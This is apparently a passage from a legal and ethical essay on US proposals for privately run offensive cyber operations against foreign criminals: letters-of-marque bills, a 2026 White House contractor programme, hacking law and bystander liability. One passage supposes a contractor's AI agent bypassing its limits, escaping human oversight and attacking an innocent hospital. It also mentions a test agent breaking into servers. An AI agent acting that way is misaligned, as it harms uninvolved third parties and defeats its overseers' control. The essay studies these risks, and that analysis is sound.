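Letters of marque once let private ships keep part of what they captured from a country's enemies, and the American Constitution still lets Congress grant them. In August 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, proposed reviving them for use against online fraudsters. He said in his office's announcement, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), that "our current tools are failing to keep pace".

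His bill, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, would let the president commission "privately armed and equipped persons" to seize people and property outside the United States. The president would decide who was responsible for an act of aggression and belonged to, or was conspiring with, a criminal enterprise involved in cybercrime. The bill sets no standard of proof and requires no hearing. It also allows a foreign government to count as a criminal enterprise, so a letter of marque could authorise something close to an act of war.

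According to the bill's findings, these enterprises use coerced labour, so a private force could capture a worker held prisoner by a gang and forced to send fraudulent messages. On Ferzan's account, she is probably not liable to any defensive harm. Quong thinks people acting under duress can be liable. But capturing her would still have to be necessary, and disabling the gang's servers might stop the fraud just as well.

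A supporter of letters of marque told The National (2026) that opponents mainly fear people "going rogue or hitting the wrong targets", but that "people go rogue all the time already". Existing misconduct is a poor reason to issue licences that could lead to more of it. His better argument was that the government could regulate licence holders, but Schweikert's bill leaves almost all of that regulation to the president.

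Meanwhile the White House was preparing its own plan. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported in December that officials wanted companies to help attack criminal and state-sponsored hackers. The strategy that followed on 6 March 2026 promised incentives for companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) points out that the strategy did not authorise companies to hack anyone.

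Cooper and colleagues also note that the administration had obtained $1 billion for offensive cyber operations while cutting roughly $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence. If Haeg is right that a defender's past neglect counts when the people the defender harms are not culpable, a government that has cut its defences will find it harder to justify a strategy that harms such people.

In July 2026 Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, introduced a narrower bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*. It would license operations, mainly digital ones, against foreign targets that the president had listed in a public registry. Licence holders could not knowingly operate against American citizens or entities, and would have to keep a log of their actions for five years. They could claim bounties from the money they recovered, and nobody could sue them for anything their letter of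 marque expressly authorised.

The bounty and the ban on lawsuits are both worrying. A bounty gives hackers a reason to pursue the richest criminals instead of the most dangerous ones, and to stop questioning a target's guilt once they find an account with money in it. The ban would prevent an innocent foreigner from suing the hacker for losses. The failed 2019 bill would at least have let some innocent people sue.

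According to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026), Lee's bill was making no progress when President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August that relied on government contracts instead.

### How the programme works

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets out a programme in which American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf.

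To be eligible, a company must show technical skill, experience of cyber operations, secure premises and vetted staff. It then signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Either department may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) expect most participants to be defence contractors and specialist hacking firms, not the victims of attacks.

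**Permitted targets.** The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. It must not be part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one, but officials may assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the definition can cover a criminal group that merely receives state support, so Hardy slightly overstates the problem when he complains that the programme excludes the state-linked hackers who do the most damage.

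**Permitted operations.** In a surveillance operation, a firm secretly enters computers without their owners' permission to collect information. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys computer systems or the data on them. Wiping a gang's server would be an effects operation.

Suppose a foreign gang's agent has stolen the company's customer records. The company can pass its logs to a participating firm under a commercial agreement. The firm works out who was responsible, plans an operation and proposes it to the National Coordination Center, the federal body that runs the programme. Two executive directors, one from each department, review the plan, and other agencies check that it does not interfere with their own work. The firm may act only after the directors give it written approval and instructions, and it works under government supervision throughout.

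The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or would amount to a use of force under international law. If the firm discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hitting an American's computer, it must stop at once, limit what it does with any information it has collected, and report the mistake.

This procedure is far too slow to interrupt an agent that finishes its work in minutes. It works better against gangs that attack repeatedly, because disabling a server today may prevent next month's thefts. The programme therefore depends on the claim that people can be liable to defensive harm between attacks. That claim is plausible for a gang already preparing its next theft, but much less so for someone who has given up crime.

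Officials often describe the aim as deterrence rather than defence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a fact sheet published with the memorandum, puts Americans' reported losses from such crime in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion and attributes them to "the absence of meaningful consequences". In Geller (2026), *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also speaks of deterring cybercrime. An operation that destroyed a server only to impose consequences would be closer to punishment than to defence, and it would be carried out on the written approval of two officials, without a trial.

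The directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still filling the programme's leadership positions and had not settled how it would pay or protect the firms. Neither department appears to have published the procedures or announced an operation since then. The public may not learn much when they do, because parts of the procedures must follow a classified annex. The directors must send the White House a progress report by February 2027, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it.

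### Whether the law protects the contractors

Everything the firms would do under the programme would normally be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The programme relies on the Act's exception for any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. No court has decided whether this exception covers a private company working for such an agency.

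The main argument for the government's reading is that a closely supervised contractor is doing the agency's work. An agency can act only through people, and the exception does not require them to be its employees. This would explain why the memorandum repeatedly emphasizes federal control. However, the exception names agencies and does not mention contractors. Cooper and colleagues think a court would be unlikely to extend the exception to a company that hacked without the government's direction.

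Even if contractors can qualify, their work must be "lawfully authorized", which the Act does not define. When American police have shut down networks of infected computers, they have usually had a court's permission or worked with foreign authorities, so judges have not had to decide how far the exception extends. A president cannot amend a criminal statute by memorandum. If federal agents would need a warrant for an operation, hiring a contractor should not remove that requirement.

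The government's reading is therefore reasonable for a firm that carries out a specific, lawful order, but much weaker for one that improvises. The exception applies only to this Act, and Cooper and Chertoff warn that firms could still face prosecution under state or foreign hacking laws. Federal officers have some immunity from state prosecution for acts within their duties, but it is unclear whether contractors share it. The Supreme Court recently held that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity from civil suits for conduct it did not specifically order or authorise.

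This could matter a great deal if the contractors use AI agents. Cooper and Chertoff point out that an agent that bypasses its limits or escapes human oversight is, by definition, operating outside government supervision. If a contractor sent an agent to disable a gang's server, and the agent moved on to a hospital that the gang had broken into, the contractor would be an operator whose agent was attacking a stranger. If the contractor had taken every precaution, it would resemble the careful firm, and the hospital could halt its agent on the same grounds. Its government contract would not strengthen its complaint.

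### What government approval changes morally

Before the memorandum, Seymour and Wales's *Partners or Provocateurs?* (2025) proposed a framework for judging such plans. Seymour works for a cyber-insurance company and Wales for a security company, but they did not recommend a particular policy. They ask what a plan is meant to achieve, which actions it allows against whom and where, what legal authority it rests on, and who is responsible when an operation harms innocent people. The possible benefits include adding to the government's capacity and disrupting criminals' equipment. The risks include escalation and diplomatic damage.

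The memorandum states a clear purpose and describes the permitted targets and operations in fairly good detail. It covers responsibility for innocent people's losses much less thoroughly than a plan for defending victims should.

Its purpose is easy to support. Hardy cites the security writer Tom Uren, who argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important criminal groups, while military and intelligence hackers have other priorities. If no public agency has time to stop a gang, hiring a firm may be the mildest defence that would work. This argument does not cover cases where a court order or phone call would be enough.

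Approval can also reduce mistakes about the target. Officials may have intelligence that a victim lacks, and they can check whether another agency already knows who owns a machine. They are also under less pressure than a victim whose records are disappearing. During the Hugging Face intrusion, a week-long review would probably have prevented a counter-attack on Modal's customer, because OpenAI came forward in that time.

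But the reviewers will depend heavily on the firm that proposes the operation. A firm that earns more by carrying out operations than by abandoning them has a reason to overstate weak evidence. The bond does little to prevent this unless the contract penalises careless proposals. Ron Deibert, Citizen Lab's director, also warned that handing such operations to companies would complicate oversight, in an essay summarised in the group's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026). He wrote it before the memorandum, whose written approvals partly address his concern, but outsiders cannot check how carefully officials grant them.

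Government approval cannot make an innocent person liable, because liability does not depend on official approval under any of the accounts discussed earlier. If a gang has hijacked a Canadian hospital's server, the hospital keeps its rights whether the person disabling the server is a victim, a contractor or an FBI agent, and any of them would need a lesser-evil justification.

The public text of the White House memorandum gives the Canadian hospital little protection. The 2019 bill had a separate but vague rule for intermediary machines. The memorandum requires operations to target only criminal groups, but it does not specify what a contractor may do to a foreign bystander's computer that a group is using. A firm must stop if it unintentionally targets an American or a computer in the United States. It would also have to stop if it hit the hospital without approval that covered it. If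 the approval did cover the hospital, the hospital would have to rely on the ban on deadly operations.

That ban may not be strict enough. It covers operations "likely" to cause death or serious injury. If "likely" means more likely than not, the ban would allow an operation with a one in five chance of killing a patient, although no plausible account of wide proportionality would permit such a risk to protect ordinary commercial records. The ban also does not cover financial harm, so an operation could bankrupt two hundred small shops without breaching it.

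Innocent people also have no clear route to compensation. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court and does not require any part of a forfeited bond to go to the people the firm has harmed. Under the Supreme Court's rule on contractors, someone harmed by an unauthorised act may find it easier to sue than someone harmed by an authorised mistake, though morally both have the same claim if neither was liable. The government could fix this by compensating the victims of authorised mistakes, which would also give the directors a reason to refuse risky plans.

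### Defending someone else

A contractor usually defends someone other than itself, but this makes little moral difference to what it may do to the thief. Most people think a stranger may help the victim of an attack, and if the thief has no right against having his server disabled, it hardly matters who disables it. Government approval is valuable here mainly because it prevents several helpers from acting at once or undoing one another's work.

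The memorandum does not require the victim's consent, but the directors should normally ask for it unless waiting would expose other victims to serious harm. Suppose a gang has encrypted a clinic's files, and the clinic is negotiating for the key to restore them. If a contractor wipes the gang's server, the only copy of the key may disappear, and the clinic would suffer much of the resulting harm.

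The difference is greater when the person harmed is innocent. Quong's permission to give one's own interests special weight does not extend to a stranger at the top of the well. A contractor is in the stranger's position because it would not be harmed if the attack succeeded, so it cannot use this permission to justify harming the hijacked user.

The argument that people can hire others to do what they may do themselves is weak here. If the man in the well were too weak to fire the ray gun, forbidding his bodyguard from firing it may seem harsh, but the bodyguard would be choosing between two innocent people, and his wages do not make one of their lives more important. The argument is even weaker for this programme, because the contractor works for the government and not for the victim.

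Lazar's appeal to special duties offers another way to justify favouring victims. A government has duties to its own citizens that it does not have to foreigners, and it might pass these on to its contractors. These duties could explain why the US government spends money protecting American companies first. It is harder to see how they could justify destroying an innocent Canadian's files to save an American's, since a government's duty to protect its citizens does not normally let it take what they need from people abroad.

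Striking back could harm other outsiders too. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that the line between criminal hackers and the government is hard to draw in Russia. The law firm Steptoe warns that a state might retaliate against a company that attacked a gang the state supports, and that escalation could also hurt companies that took no part. Because the memorandum presumes that a group is independent, officials are more likely to mistake a state-backed gang for ordinary criminals when the evidence is unclear, even though unclear evidence is a good reason to be cautious.

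### Which operators the programme reaches

The programme is aimed at thieves, but only those who belong to a foreign group. It may therefore not cover a Canadian working alone, and it does not cover an American gang. The suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code could qualify as a target unless clear intelligence showed that the Chinese government wholly directed it. These differences do not affect whether a thief is liable.

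The **careless firm** appears to fall outside the programme if it is American, because it is not a foreign group. A foreign firm is a slightly harder case because the memorandum does not define cyber-enabled crime. But the main American hacking offences require intent, and a firm that only wanted market prices probably did not intend to break into anyone's servers. It would be a mistake to treat such a firm as a criminal organisation just because its agent broke in.

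The **careful firm** has an even stronger claim to be outside the programme, wherever it is based. McMahan might hold it liable to having its agent halted, but that is very different from belonging to a criminal gang.

The **hijacked user** is not a permitted target either. If the outsider who took over her agent belongs to a foreign gang, the programme can pursue him instead, which fits Renzo's view that the manipulator should bear the harm where possible. Her laptop has less protection than she does. A contractor that hits it by mistake must stop if she lives in the United States, but if she lives in France, her protection depends on what the directors approved.

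OpenAI would probably have been outside the programme in July 2026 for the same reasons as a careless American firm. The memorandum mentions operations "directed at a United States person" only to require any legal authorisation they need, such as a warrant. This requirement might apply to an American member of a foreign gang, but it does not make an American company whose test has gone wrong count as a foreign criminal group.

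The exclusion of American companies has a good moral basis, though it is unrelated to how responsible they are. A victim can telephone an American company, ask a court to order it to stop its agent, or sue it afterwards. These remedies are milder than a break-in and usually make one unnecessary. But nationality is only a rough guide to whether a milder remedy exists. The same remedies are available against a reputable firm in Toronto, and an American thief who hides his identity may be no easier to telephone than a Russian one.

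The company under attack has to identify a foreign criminal group before a contractor can obtain approval. Until it does, or if the agent belongs to an American firm, the programme gives the company no new power to strike back, and the company still has to rely on blocking, decoys and other lawful defences on its own systems.
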